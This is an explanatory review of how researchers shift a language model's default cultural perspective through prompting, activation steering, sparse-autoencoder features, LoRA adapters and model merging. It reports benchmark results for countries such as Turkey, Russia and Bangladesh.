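# Activation steering, adapters and model merging for switching a language model's cultural perspective

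## What it means to switch a model's cultural perspective

A large language model learns to continue text from an enormous body of writing, much of it in English. Many questions have different answers in different countries. When users do not say which country they mean, the model tends to give the answer that holds in the United States, or in the West more broadly. A model's cultural perspective is the set of facts, norms and values it treats as the default. Researchers have tried to change it through the prompt, the activations (the numbers a model computes while it runs) and the weights (the numbers it learned in training).

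*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o answered "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is. Pumpkins in Japan are mostly green, and the model answered "green" when the question named Japan. The model had the fact, but asking in Japanese wasn't enough to elicit it. Veselovsky and colleagues call this shortfall the explicit–implicit gap. *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* (2025) notes that in earlier experiments, models prompted in English without cultural context also typically defaulted to a Western or even a US setting. In the pumpkin example, switching the model's cultural perspective means getting it to answer "green" for a Japanese user, either by naming Japan in the prompt or by changing the model so that the prompt doesn't have to name it.

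### Facts, norms and values

The word "culture" covers several things in this research, and a method that changes one of them may not change the others. *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP* (Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen, 2024) surveys 127 publications and separately defines elements of culture, including knowledge, norms and values.

Facts and customs are the easiest to test because someone who lives in the place can usually say whether an answer is right. For example, the same kind of tropical storm is called a hurricane in the United States and a typhoon in Korea. The pumpkin example is also in this category, as is much of Veselovsky and colleagues' benchmark, which includes questions about which of two first names or two cities is more likely to be the user's.

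Norms are rules of conduct. *NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,633 short situations about etiquette in 75 countries. In one, a dinner guest empties his plate to show how much he enjoyed the meal. This breaks a norm in Egypt, where leaving a little food signifies abundance and shows appreciation. A model may be able to recite a norm and still fail to apply it, so *NormAd* leaves place names out of the situations and presents them with one of three hints: the rule itself, the country alone, or the country plus an abstract value such as "hygiene in dining".

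Values are harder to determine. Liu and colleagues follow the psychologist Shalom Schwartz in defining them as beliefs about desirable ends or behaviours, ranked by importance. How much religion should count in public life is a question of values, and people who live in the same place disagree about it, so there is no single local answer to look up. Values also need separating from norms. In the Egyptian dinner example, guest and host both care about appreciation for the meal and differ only over how to express it. *The Culture Within* (2026) separates the two in its benchmark, CultureLens, which takes norms from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational resource, turns each into a scenario with two possible responses, and then tags the norm with values from a list of 19 that includes face, humility and personal security.

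AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, examined 20 benchmarks and found that most treat culture either as a stock of facts or as a set of attitudes that a survey can capture. A benchmark can therefore look cross-cultural while testing "only one thin slice of culture", as *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) puts it. In *CultureMINE*, a survey of more than 375 papers, Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues (2026) distinguish predicting how a population would answer a values survey from behaving in line with that population's values. A model could predict the answers well without reflecting those values in the advice it gives. When a paper reports that it has moved a model towards Turkey, what that means depends on whether it measured factual knowledge, survey predictions or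 behaviour, since better guesses about Turkish first names are no evidence about the model's position on divorce.

Most of this work also labels cultures by country or language, and these labels are rough. Tofu pudding is typically sweet in southern China and salty in the north, so even a question about dessert has no single Chinese answer. People within a country also disagree about norms. *Whose Norms?* (2026) found that human agreement was lowest when participants judged scenarios from their own country. Countries remain the usual unit largely because survey data are organized by country.

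### The World Values Survey and its map

Any claim about a model's values needs human data for comparison, and many of these studies use the World Values Survey (WVS), which has asked people around the world about belief, family, politics and trust since the early 1980s. *WVS World Values Survey* describes it as the largest non-commercial study of its kind and says the eighth wave began in January 2024. The European Values Study, a sister project, shares many of the WVS's questions. According to European Values Study's *new dataset versions*, the joint data for 2017 to 2022 cover more than 156,000 respondents in 92 countries or regions.

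The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed these surveys into a map with two axes. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress individual freedom and well-being. Ten questions fix a country's place. *Inglehart’s values* sorts them by axis:

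| Axis | Questions |
|---|---|
| Traditional vs secular-rational | How important God is; whether abortion is justifiable; national pride; whether more respect for authority would be good; whether children should learn obedience and religious faith, or independence and determination |
| Survival vs self-expression | Happiness; whether one has signed a petition; whether homosexuality is justifiable; whether most people can be trusted; whether order and stable prices matter more than free speech and a say in government |

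To turn answers into coordinates, researchers standardise the responses and run a principal component analysis, which finds the few weighted sums of the answers along which respondents differ most. They then average the scores for each country. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, repeated the procedure on 393,536 individual responses and found that the two axes account for 39% of the variation. Inglehart and Welzel report that the axes account for more than 70% of the variation between countries. The map therefore summarises differences between countries fairly well, but it is a poor guide to any one person.

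The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) presents its two axes as what human belief systems "boil down to", despite their nuances. But *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) uses the axes only as rough anchors, because they can hide cultural and geographical detail.

Researchers can place a model on the map by asking it the same ten questions. Tao and colleagues did this with five OpenAI models and measured the straight-line distance from each model to each country. When the prompt named no country, GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. GPT-4o gave the American answer about pumpkins but was closest to Finland on values, which is another reason to keep facts and values separate. Models often refuse direct survey questions or choose the middle of the scale, so Dang and colleagues rewrite each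 question as a dilemma. "How important is religion in your life?" becomes a choice about whether a company should replace religious holidays with elective ones, and the score is the probability the model assigns to option A relative to option B.

### Cultural prompting

Cultural prompting means naming a country in the prompt, or describing a person from it, so that the model answers from that country's perspective. Tao and colleagues tested a prompt that begins "You are an average human being born in Thailand and living in Thailand" and continues with the survey question. Veselovsky and colleagues put a shorter phrase, "I live in Turkey", before the question.

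Naming the country in the prompt is the baseline that every other method has to beat, and it is harder to beat than it may look. A prompt needs no training or access to the model's internals, works in any language the model handles, and takes one sentence to change. It also works to a degree. In tests by Tao and colleagues, it moved GPT-4o closer to the survey data for 71% of countries, though further away for some others. Writing the prompt in the local language without naming a place is a weaker substitute, because Spanish or Arabic does not identify a single country, and the pumpkin example shows that even Japanese may fail to do so. Local-language prompts do help somewhat when the society is also named. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) found that models understate how much everyday norms differ between societies,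 and that switching from English to the local language removed between 22% and 69% of the shortfall, depending on the model.

### Adding a vector to the residual stream

The remaining methods reach inside the model. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector of the current token and those of earlier tokens, computes something from them, and adds the result to what was already there:

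h(j) = h(j−1) + g(j)

Here h(j) is the token's vector after layer j, and g(j) is what that layer adds. The vector is a running sum that every layer takes as input and adds to. Researchers call it the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced this picture. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by another matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

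Activation steering puts one extra term into the sum:

h′ = h + αv

The steering vector v is a fixed direction, and the steering strength α sets how far to move along it, with a negative α moving the opposite way. Veselovsky and colleagues compute v from two groups of prompts. One group contains a hint such as "I live in Turkey" and elicits the local answer, and the other has the same prompts without the hint and elicits the default answer. At a chosen layer, they average the activation vectors of each group and subtract one average from the other. Shared features such as topic and format should largely cancel, leaving the difference the country made. Dang and colleagues use the same arithmetic on different pairs, which gives the vector a different meaning. For instance, they pair each dilemma with its traditional and its secular-rational option, so their vector represents one end of a value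 axis rather than a country.

The effect on an answer is simple to work out if one adds the vector after the last layer and ignores a final rescaling step. Every token k has its own row of numbers w(k) in the output matrix, and its score rises by α times the dot product of w(k) and v. The log-odds of "green" against "orange" therefore change by

α (w(green) − w(orange)) · v

which is a straight line in α. In practice researchers add the vector earlier, the later layers process the altered sum, and the response need not be a straight line any more. Finding a good layer and strength is then a matter of trial. Dang and colleagues tested the layers with α at 0.2, kept the four with the strongest and most consistent effect, and chose the final α that brought the model nearest to the target country on the map.

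A vector made from averages may carry along things nobody wanted, such as a change of tone. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to get at cleaner ingredients. An SAE is a separate, smaller network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and b is a constant. Training pushes nearly all of the amounts f to zero for any given token. People can often label a feature by reading the texts on which it is active, and they can steer the model by turning that feature up or down.

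### Changing the weights

A layer computes its contribution mostly by multiplying vectors by matrices of weights. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new data, changes those matrices, and in its full form it changes all of them. *LoRA* (2021) proposed a cheaper form, low-rank adaptation, in which the original matrix W₀ stays frozen and training adjusts only a small addition:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is much smaller than d or k. *BaLoRA* (2026) explains that B starts as all zeros, so the adapter has no effect at the start of training. After training, an engineer can fold BA into W₀, and the model runs as fast as it did before. The engineer can also keep BA separate and detach it when the next user comes from somewhere else. *LoTR* (2024) points out that several adapted versions can share one base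 model this way.

Steering adds the same term, αv, whatever the text is about, whereas an adapter adds BAx, which depends on the layer's input x. The adapter can therefore add one vector when the text is about pumpkins and another when it is about weddings, though all such vectors lie in a space of at most r dimensions.

Merging starts from models that already exist. Suppose one group has fine-tuned a base model on Japanese data and another has fine-tuned the same base on Turkish data. Subtracting the base from each gives two task vectors, τ₁ = W₁ − W₀ and τ₂ = W₂ − W₀, and a merged model adds them back in chosen proportions:

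W = W₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + …

With two models and both λ set to one half, W₀ cancels and the result is the average of W₁ and W₂. The matrices must have the same shape to be subtracted, so the models must share an architecture. In the task-vector form, they must also share a base. Subtracting W₀ from W₀ + BA leaves BA, so an adapter is also a task vector and can be merged. The merged model has no separate part to detach, and the prompt alone determines which culture's training shows in the output.

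The methods differ greatly in size. A single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights. A rank-16 adapter for it consists of two smaller matrices with 131,072 parameters in total, less than 1% of the original. A steering vector for a residual stream of that width has 4,096 numbers. Adapters normally sit on many matrices at once, however. In a model with 32 layers and four such matrices in each, rank-16 adapters would add up to 16.8 million parameters, as many as one full matrix, while steering at four layers would take 16,384 numbers. Storing a steering vector for every country in the WVS would take very little space, while storing a fully fine-tuned model for each would take a great deal.

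| Method | Access it requires | Data it requires | What someone must choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural prompting | Text in, text out | None | Country and wording |
| Steering | Activations while the model runs | Contrasting prompts | Layer and strength α |
| LoRA adapter | Weights, and computing power for training | Training text or answers for each culture | Which matrices, and rank r |
| Merging | Weights of every model in the merge | None beyond what trained those models, though tuning λ needs test questions | Which models, and a λ for each |

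The need for access to a model's weights rules out more methods than any other requirement. Someone who can only send text to a company's model can only prompt it. Veselovsky and colleagues could prompt GPT-4o, but they steered Gemma 2 9B, whose weights Google has published.

People with access to a model's weights disagree about which method to use. Some would use activation steering because they think the model already has the local knowledge and steering only has to bring it out. Others would train adapters on each culture's own data because they think much of that knowledge is missing or too weak. A third group would merge models so that one model serves many cultures and nobody has to choose which module to load at run time. The rest would use only prompts, and they question what the other methods add to a sentence that names the country.

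## The case for steering towards knowledge a model already has

The argument for steering starts from the pumpkin example. The word "Japan" contains no information about pumpkins, so if naming Japan is enough to get the right answer from GPT-4o, the model must already have had the fact. If most cultural mistakes are like this one, training on more Turkish or Bengali text is a slow way to fix them, because the model already has the knowledge. It would be enough to find what the sentence "I live in Turkey" changes inside the model and make the same change without the sentence.

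Veselovsky and colleagues argue in detail that poor answers in other languages do not show that a model lacks the knowledge to give better ones. Earlier researchers had questioned models in other languages without naming a country, got poor answers, and advised people not to trust ChatGPT outside English. Veselovsky and colleagues accept that the answers are poor, but they see these tests as measuring what ordinary users are likely to get. In their view, a test measures what a model is capable of when it names the country.

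### The size of the gap

Their benchmark has 11,974 items about Bangladesh, France, Russia, Turkey and the United States, in Bengali, French, Russian, Turkish and English. Each item offers two options, and in most of them one option is local and the other American. The items come from four datasets:

- Names: is the user more likely to be called Sergey or Bill?
- Cities: does the user more likely live in Chicago or Istanbul?
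- Customs, food and laws, in questions that OpenAI's o1-preview model wrote: is the most common alcoholic drink "around here" rakı or whiskey?
- CulturalBench, an existing benchmark, with the country names removed and each right answer paired with a wrong one.

The explicit–implicit gap is a difference between two accuracies. For Turkey it is

gap = accuracy (English question with "I live in Turkey") − accuracy (Turkish question with no country)

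The gap averaged over the five countries was 37 points in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, 35 in Gemma 2 9B, 22 in Gemma 2 27B and 20 in Llama 3.1 70B. The larger model in each family had the smaller gap. The largest single gap, 68 points, was for Bengali in Aya 8B, a model built to be multilingual.

For the United States, the comparison is between a plain English question and the same question with "I live in the United States" in front. The extra sentence made a difference of 43 points in Llama 3.1 70B and 34 in GPT-4o, the largest gap either model had for any country. This is odd, because it would make little difference if English simply meant America to these models. Without the American results, the average gap falls to 14 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 11 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's figure also includes many refusals, which count as wrong answers even though declining to guess a stranger's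 home town is hardly a cultural failure. Without context, it declined to answer 64% of the city questions and 32% of the name questions.

Very small cues closed much of the gap, which is good evidence for the argument. Putting one French word, such as "baguette" or "euro", before the question cut Gemma 2 9B's gap for France from 34 points to 9. A Turkish word cut the gap for Turkey from 38 to 21. Telling Gemma 2 9B only the user's language raised its average accuracy from 60.4% to 83.8%, close to the 88.1% it reached with the country named. The same hint helped the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B much less, raising its accuracy from 55.5% to 64.5%, compared with 89.8% with the country named.

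In longer conversations, models can also work out where a user comes from and still not use that in the answer, as the title of *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) indicates. The paper uses conversations that omit, hint at or state the user's background, followed by questions about matters such as temperature, distance and prices.

### What a right answer proves

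Some of these questions are better evidence of cultural knowledge than others. Gemma 2 9B got every city question right once the prompt named the country, but this only required knowing, for example, that Istanbul is in Turkey. The name questions are much the same. The benchmark also favours well-known facts, because Veselovsky and colleagues used the 100 most common names for each sex and the 20 largest cities. A language model wrote the questions about customs, so they can only cover what at least one language model had already learned. Testing a model on a benchmark made this way is therefore likely to show that the knowledge is present, but reveals little about customs that no model learned in training.

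Choosing between two options is also easier than answering freely. In *The Culture Within*, three models told only the country chose the documented local behaviour 76% to 87% of the time when given fixed options, but followed it only 58% to 75% of the time when answering in their own words. Naming the country improved free answers by 15 to 23 points and multiple-choice answers by 6 to 11, so part of the problem is that the models fail to use knowledge they have. But when the prompt also stated the local norm, free answers matched it 93% to 96% of the time, so naming the country did not recover everything. A steering vector that imitates the effect of naming the country will probably miss the same cases.

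### Building the vector

Veselovsky and colleagues built their vectors for Gemma 2 9B, a 42-layer model, by taking the average activation with the country sentence and subtracting the average without it.

1. Use only the questions on which adding "I live in Turkey" switches the model's answer to the Turkish option.
2. End every prompt with "My guess is", and leave the options unnumbered, so that the model's next step is to write out its choice in words.
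3. Take the activations for the averages from the last token of each prompt. By that point the model has read the whole question and is about to answer.
4. When a new question arrives, let the model read it as usual. Then add the vector at the same layer for each token the model generates.

The last step makes steering a narrower intervention than a prompt. The sentence "I live in Turkey" affects how the model processes everything after it, at every layer. The vector is added at only one late layer while the model writes, so it doesn't affect how the model processes the question. Veselovsky and colleagues suspect this is why their steered stories were more varied than the prompted ones.

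They tried layers 15 to 30, with α from −2 to 2. Steering helped from around layer 19 to about layer 28, and α = 2 was usually the best strength.

Another experiment by Veselovsky and colleagues suggests why these layers work. They used activation patching, which means copying an activation from one run of a model into another to see how the answer changes. The first run's prompt named the country and labelled its options A and B. The second run's prompt asked the same question without naming a country and labelled its options 1 and 2. The different labels make it possible to tell what the copied activation contains. Copying it at an early layer had no effect, because the second prompt's own context overwrote it. Copying it at a very late layer made the model output the first run's letter. Between about layers 23 and 30, copying it made the model more likely to give the number of the local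 option in the second prompt. At that depth, then, the activation already carries the country but isn't yet tied to a particular letter. Patching from a prompt in the local language, with no country named, had a weaker effect at the same layers.

### How much of the gap the vector closes

Naming the country is the natural ceiling for a vector that imitates it. The share of the gap that steering recovers is

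share = (steered − implicit) / (explicit − implicit)

For Turkey, Gemma 2 9B gave the local answer 55.9% of the time with no hint, 91.9% with the country named and 78.3% with the best vector. Naming the country raised the rate by 36.0 percentage points and the vector raised it by 22.4, or 62% as much. For France, the three rates were 54.7%, 88.4% and 66.2%, so the vector's gain was 11.5 points out of 33.7, or 34%.

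The table gives the same calculation for all five countries. The "names vector" comes only from the questions about first names. The "universal vector" for each country is the average of the other four countries' vectors, so the one tested on Turkey contains no Turkish data.

| Country | No hint | Names vector | Universal vector | Country named | Share closed by names vector | Share closed by universal vector |
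|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 62.8% | 74.2% | 69.2% | 89.4% | 43% | 24% |
| France | 54.7% | 66.2% | 58.6% | 88.4% | 34% | 12% |
| Russia | 53.2% | 80.2% | 69.0% | 87.7% | 78% | 46% |
| Turkey | 55.9% | 78.3% | 68.0% | 91.9% | 62% | 34% |
| United States | 52.4% | 72.0% | 61.0% | 88.3% | 55% | 24% |

Guessing between two options would score 50%, so the unsteered model was barely using the language of the question. Adding one vector at one layer raised the score considerably, but steering never scored as high as naming the country. The steering scores are also slightly inflated because they use the layer and strength that worked best for each country. The same vectors lowered the model's scores on MMLU and TruthfulQA, two general tests of knowledge and truthfulness.

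### Transfer to other tasks and languages

If the names vector only made Turkish names more likely, it would be useless for questions about drinks. Veselovsky and colleagues tested this by steering with the names vector on the other three datasets:

| Dataset | No hint | Names vector | Country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 55.2% | 77.1% | 91.4% |
| Cities | 46.6% | 89.6% | 100% |
| Questions by o1-preview | 48.4% | 62.4% | 84.4% |
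| CulturalBench | 74.2% | 79.8% | 88.2% |

The names vector clearly does more than favour certain names. On cities it did slightly better than vectors built from all four datasets together. But it transferred unevenly, closing 81% of the gap on cities and only about 40% on the last two datasets, and on CulturalBench the margins of error overlap. The cities task resembles the names task because both require the model to match a proper noun to a country. Steering helped less on the questions about what people eat, drink and celebrate, which are closer to what most people mean by culture.

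Vectors also carried over between languages. Veselovsky and colleagues computed vectors from English prompts and applied them while the model answered in Turkish, Russian, French or Bengali. Adding the vectors made local answers more frequent, and subtracting them made American answers more frequent. The phrase "I live in Turkey" seems to add much the same information at these layers whether the rest of the conversation is in English or Turkish.

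Veselovsky and colleagues also built vectors by subtracting English questions from their local-language versions, with no country named. These vectors worked less well, raising local answers by only about 7 points on average. In Turkish they reached 65.4%, compared with 76.3% for the vector built from English prompts with and without the country named.

The universal vector has the weakest results but would be the most useful in practice. A developer who adds a Turkish vector has to know that the user wants Turkish answers, and could get a better score by putting "I live in Turkey" in the prompt. With a universal vector, the developer could add the same vector for every user and let the language of each question determine the country. The universal vector closed between 12% and 46% of the gap. For France, the improvement from 54.7% to 58.6% was within the margin of error. Veselovsky and colleagues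 call this evidence preliminary and say they did not test the universal vector rigorously.

### Does the vector only mean "not American"?

Most of the two-option questions set a local answer against an American one, so a vector that only pushed the model away from American answers would look like a Turkish vector on Turkish questions and a Russian vector on Russian ones. This would also explain why a universal vector works. Veselovsky and colleagues raise this objection, and it fits well with the fact that they had to subtract the universal vector to get more American answers in the two-option test.

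Their reply is a second test with five options, one from each country:

| Country | No hint | Own vector | Universal vector | Country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 41.8% | 71.9% | 53.7% | 86.3% |
| France | 23.3% | 30.8% | 29.2% | 86.0% |
| Russia | 28.6% | 54.2% | 56.5% | 91.4% |
| Turkey | 28.5% | 52.6% | 44.1% | 84.1% |
| United States | 21.9% | 59.6% | 37.1% | 84.8% |

Guessing among the five options would now score 20%, and ruling out the American option before guessing would score 25%. The Bangladeshi, Russian and Turkish vectors scored far above 25%.

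This doesn't quite settle the matter, because a model that reads a question in Turkish may already lean towards the Turkish option. Suppose the vector only removed the American answers, and the model then spread them over the other options in proportion to its existing preferences. The Turkish score would still rise from 28.5% to 52.6% if the unsteered model chose the American option about 46% of the time. The table shows how often the model picked the local answer, but not which wrong answers it picked less often after steering, so this explanation remains possible.

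The American row is better evidence against the objection. This time Veselovsky and colleagues added the universal vector instead of subtracting it, and American answers to English questions rose from 21.9% to 37.1%. That vector is an average of the Bangladeshi, French, Russian and Turkish vectors, so if it meant "not American", adding it should have reduced American answers. The result fits better with a vector that makes the model answer for whichever country suits the prompt.

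The result for France was again weak. The French vector raised the score by 7.5 points, while naming France raised it by almost 63, so the vector closed 12% of the gap. The claim that steering can recover a model's local knowledge is much better supported for Russia and Bangladesh than for France.

The vectors may also be less precise than a five-way test can show. Veselovsky and colleagues asked in English for a local recipe and a traditional dance, with each country's vector switched on. The French vector produced cassoulet and the cancan. The Turkish one produced muhammara, which the model described as a Syrian dip, and the dabke, a dance from the Levant. The Russian vector produced Ukrainian borscht, and the Bangladeshi one produced Bharatanatyam, a classical dance from Tamil Nadu in India. These are single samples, but several contain the same kind of error, a dish or dance from a neighbouring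 country or region. The multiple-choice test could not have detected this error because it had no Syrian, Ukrainian or Indian options. A "Turkish" vector might represent a wider region that includes Turkey.

Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*, tested the same kind of vector on a newer model, Gemma 3 12B. They used four-option questions from BLEnD, a benchmark of everyday life with questions and answers supplied by native speakers. They removed the country names and asked the questions in Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic. In each language they used 100 questions to build the vector, another 100 to choose the layer, and about 20,000 others for the test, so they didn't pick the best setting after seeing the test results. Average accuracy rose from 47.6% to 55.3% with the vector added at layer 28, but only to 48.7% at layer 20. Korean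 gained almost 13 points, and Arabic, which they scored against answers from Algeria, gained about 2.

Han and colleagues also tested whether a model can lose its local knowledge. Developers often train multilingual models to give the same answer in every language. This is useful when the answer is the same everywhere, such as how much of the body is water, but harmful when it varies by country, such as the emergency number. This training lowered the models' scores on BLEnD, by up to 3.4 points depending on the method. Steering brought back some of the local answers, which suggests that the training had suppressed the knowledge without erasing it. But the most heavily trained models responded less to steering than the original did, and Han and colleagues conclude that part of the loss is permanent. Their evidence suggests that steering towards existing knowledge works best before this kind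 of training.

Nearly all of these measurements use short answers. *YaPO* (2026), which trains sparse steering vectors instead of averaging activations, suggests that averaged vectors may be good enough for short answers but harm longer text.

### Steering with language vectors

In *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026), Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) tried a variant that needs no cultural questions. They reasoned that a model's representations of a language and of its speakers' culture overlap, so steering the model towards the Irish language might help it answer questions about Ireland.

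They built their vectors from FLORES, a collection of the same sentences in many languages. For each language, they averaged the model's activations over 1,000 sentences and subtracted the average for the other languages. Because the sentences are translations of one another, the subtraction removes most of their subject matter and leaves the language. They then added the vector at layer 26 of Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger model than the one Veselovsky and colleagues steered.

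The test was SemEval-2026 Task 7, a competition that extended BLEnD to more than 30 language-culture pairs. The multiple-choice questions are in English and name the place, as in "What sports do men like to watch the most in Ireland?" The four options come from different countries.

The DFKI system scored 86.96% and came 7th of 17, almost 10 points behind the winner. *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, the organisers' paper (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026), reports results for the newly collected data only, since models may have trained on the older BLEnD questions. On the new data, the DFKI system scored 89.17%, below both GPT-4.1 (92.69%) and a Qwen model (89.59%) with simple prompts. The DFKI system beat the overall winner on Egypt, by 94.84% to 91.03%, but a comparison between different models doesn't isolate the effect of steering.

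Al Ghussin and colleagues later isolated the effect of the vectors by running six models with and without them. The largest improvement for any single place was about 1.5 points, and other places got worse. Averaged over all places, no setting gained as much as half a point. Layer 26, which they had chosen on the development data, was not the best choice. In the later tests, Qwen2.5-72B did best with steering at layer 2 or 3, depending on the prompt, and at layer 7 or 8 on short written answers. Random vectors of the same length had an average effect close to zero. The language vectors had larger effects, some of them clearly negative, so they did influence the model but did not reliably improve it.

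This is weaker evidence against steering than it may appear. Every question already named the place, which gave the models the cue that Veselovsky and colleagues' vectors are meant to replace, so steering had little room to improve the answers. The DFKI team also scaled each vector to a length of one, whereas Veselovsky and colleagues used the full difference between their averages and usually doubled it. The two interventions may therefore have differed greatly in size.

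The DFKI results do count against treating a language as a stand-in for a culture. Spain, Mexico and Ecuador all received the same Spanish vector, and North and South Korea shared a Korean one. Where FLORES had no close match, the team used approximations, some of them distant, such as the Malay vector for questions in Singaporean Mandarin and the Sinhala vector for those in Sri Lankan Tamil. Veselovsky and colleagues got their weakest country-specific results when they subtracted English prompts from translated ones, which also isolates a language more than a place. They got better vectors by comparing prompts that named the country with prompts that did not.

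## Steering with sparse and learned features

Veselovsky and colleagues built their vectors by subtracting one average from another, so the vectors contain everything that separates the two groups of prompts. If the prompts come in pairs that differ only by "I live in Turkey", the vector will contain little else. But most text about a culture doesn't come in such pairs. Suppose a developer averages the activations over sentences about Turkey and subtracts the average over sentences about the United States. If the sentences about Turkey are mostly about food and those about the United States are mostly about politics, the vector will push the model towards food as well as towards Turkey.

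Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, measured this problem, though not for culture. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark that scores how well a steered model works a given concept into fluent, relevant answers. They built averaged vectors from examples with a natural mix of topics, then built them again with about 90% of the examples from one group of topics. The skewed vectors scored 46% lower (0.306 instead of 0.565) and pointed in nearly the same direction as the unwanted topic, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 (1 means identical direction). When Xenos and colleagues removed the topic's direction, the score recovered to 0.583. Someone building a vector for Turkey may not know which unwanted direction to remove.

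There are two common ways around this. One is to break activations into features and keep those that vary with the country. The other is to train the vector on examples of better and worse answers instead of averaging.

Steering with sparse features requires a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and researchers disagree about how well SAE features steer a model. The original AxBench paper concluded that even simple baselines steer better. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) reply that this result depended on how the features were chosen and labelled. They relabelled features of Gemma 2 using tagged posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and tuned each feature's strength separately. The features they selected steered the model almost as well as AxBench's LoRA adapter, but a prompt still did better.

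### Cultural Embeddings

Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, used SAE features in a method called Cultural Embeddings (CuE). They started from CANDLE, a collection of statements about cultures, and kept the 22 countries with at least 500 statements. For each country, they drew 100 statements and had GPT-4.1 write another 100 that didn't name the country. After a check by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 4,334 statements remained.

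Khanuja and colleagues included the generated statements because every CANDLE statement names its country. When they used CANDLE alone with Gemma 2 2B, 14% of the features they selected came from the model's first layer, where features mostly respond to words such as "Indian". With the generated statements included, the figure was 0.17%.

At each layer, an SAE turns every token of a statement into feature activations. For each feature, CuE keeps the highest activation anywhere in the statement, since the telling word may come at any point. It then computes the mutual information between the feature's activation A and the country label C:

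I(A; C) = Σ P(a, c) log [ P(a, c) / (P(a) P(c)) ]

This measure is zero when a feature behaves the same way for every country, and it grows as the activation narrows down which country the statement is about. CuE ranks the features of all layers together and selects from the top until the selected features account for 10% of the total.

The paper illustrates the method with nine invented statements, three each about Japan, the United States and the United Kingdom, and four features: rice, baseball, tea and breakfast. Each country has one statement about breakfast, so that feature carries no information about the country and drops out. If one counts the features simply as on or off, rice and baseball carry 0.46 bits each. Tea, which appears for both Japan and the UK, carries 0.31. Averaging the three remaining features over a country's statements gives its prototype, and subtracting the mean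 of the other prototypes gives the steering direction:

| | Rice | Baseball | Tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 4.67 | 0 | 1.67 |
| United States | 0 | 4.33 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 0 | 0 | 5.00 |
| Mean of US and UK | 0 | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| Direction for Japan | 4.67 | −2.17 | −0.83 |

The SAE's decoder holds a direction d in the residual stream for each feature, so the last row translates into a steering vector:

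v = 4.67 d(rice) − 2.17 d(baseball) − 0.83 d(tea)

The model then runs with αv added to its activations, as in ordinary steering.

The tea term is negative because, although a third of the Japanese statements mention tea, the British ones mention it more. Steering towards Japan therefore makes the model less likely to bring it up. The vector contains what sets a country apart from the others in the sample, which may differ from what is typical there and depends on which countries are included. The real list has England, Scotland and the United Kingdom separately, so British habits count three times in the average that CuE subtracts from Japan's prototype.

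In Gemma 2 9B, Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey share a selected feature for olives and olive oil. The features most specific to Russia concern sanctions and international relations. A late-layer feature with the automated description "Islam, cultural context" is near the top of the lists for both Egypt and Turkey. CuE builds a vector for each of the model's 42 layers and adds all of them, whereas Veselovsky and colleagues steered at one layer.

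### Steering against a prompt that names the country

Khanuja and colleagues tested CuE on Veselovsky and colleagues' creative-writing prompts, which include a story about a boy and his kite and an explanation of photosynthesis for a five-year-old. They compared the steered model with an unsteered one that received an extra sentence such as "I am from Thailand". Two language models judged which text was more faithful to the target culture and which used rarer cultural material. Disagreements between the judges counted as ties.

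When the prompt named no country, the steered texts from Gemma 2 9B won 48% of comparisons on faithfulness and lost 24%, and won 53% on rarity and lost 17%. Steering also helped when the prompt named the country, winning 55% of comparisons on faithfulness and 59% on rarity against the same prompt without steering. CuE looks like an improvement on Veselovsky and colleagues' vectors, which never did as well as naming the country, but the results aren't directly comparable because CuE was evaluated by judges' preferences and their main test used questions with correct answers.

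Results varied widely by country. Steering won 19 of 25 faithfulness comparisons for Thailand and lost 3, but it won 5 and lost 11 for Egypt, and won 5 and lost 10 for Israel. When the prompt also named the country, Egypt improved to 13 wins and 5 losses, and Israel to 9 and 6. Khanuja and colleagues suggest that these two vectors carry relevant knowledge but don't identify the country on their own, and say they do not know why. Egypt's "Islam, cultural context" feature fits that explanation because it could apply to dozens of countries, but Turkey has the same feature and is not among the failures they describe.

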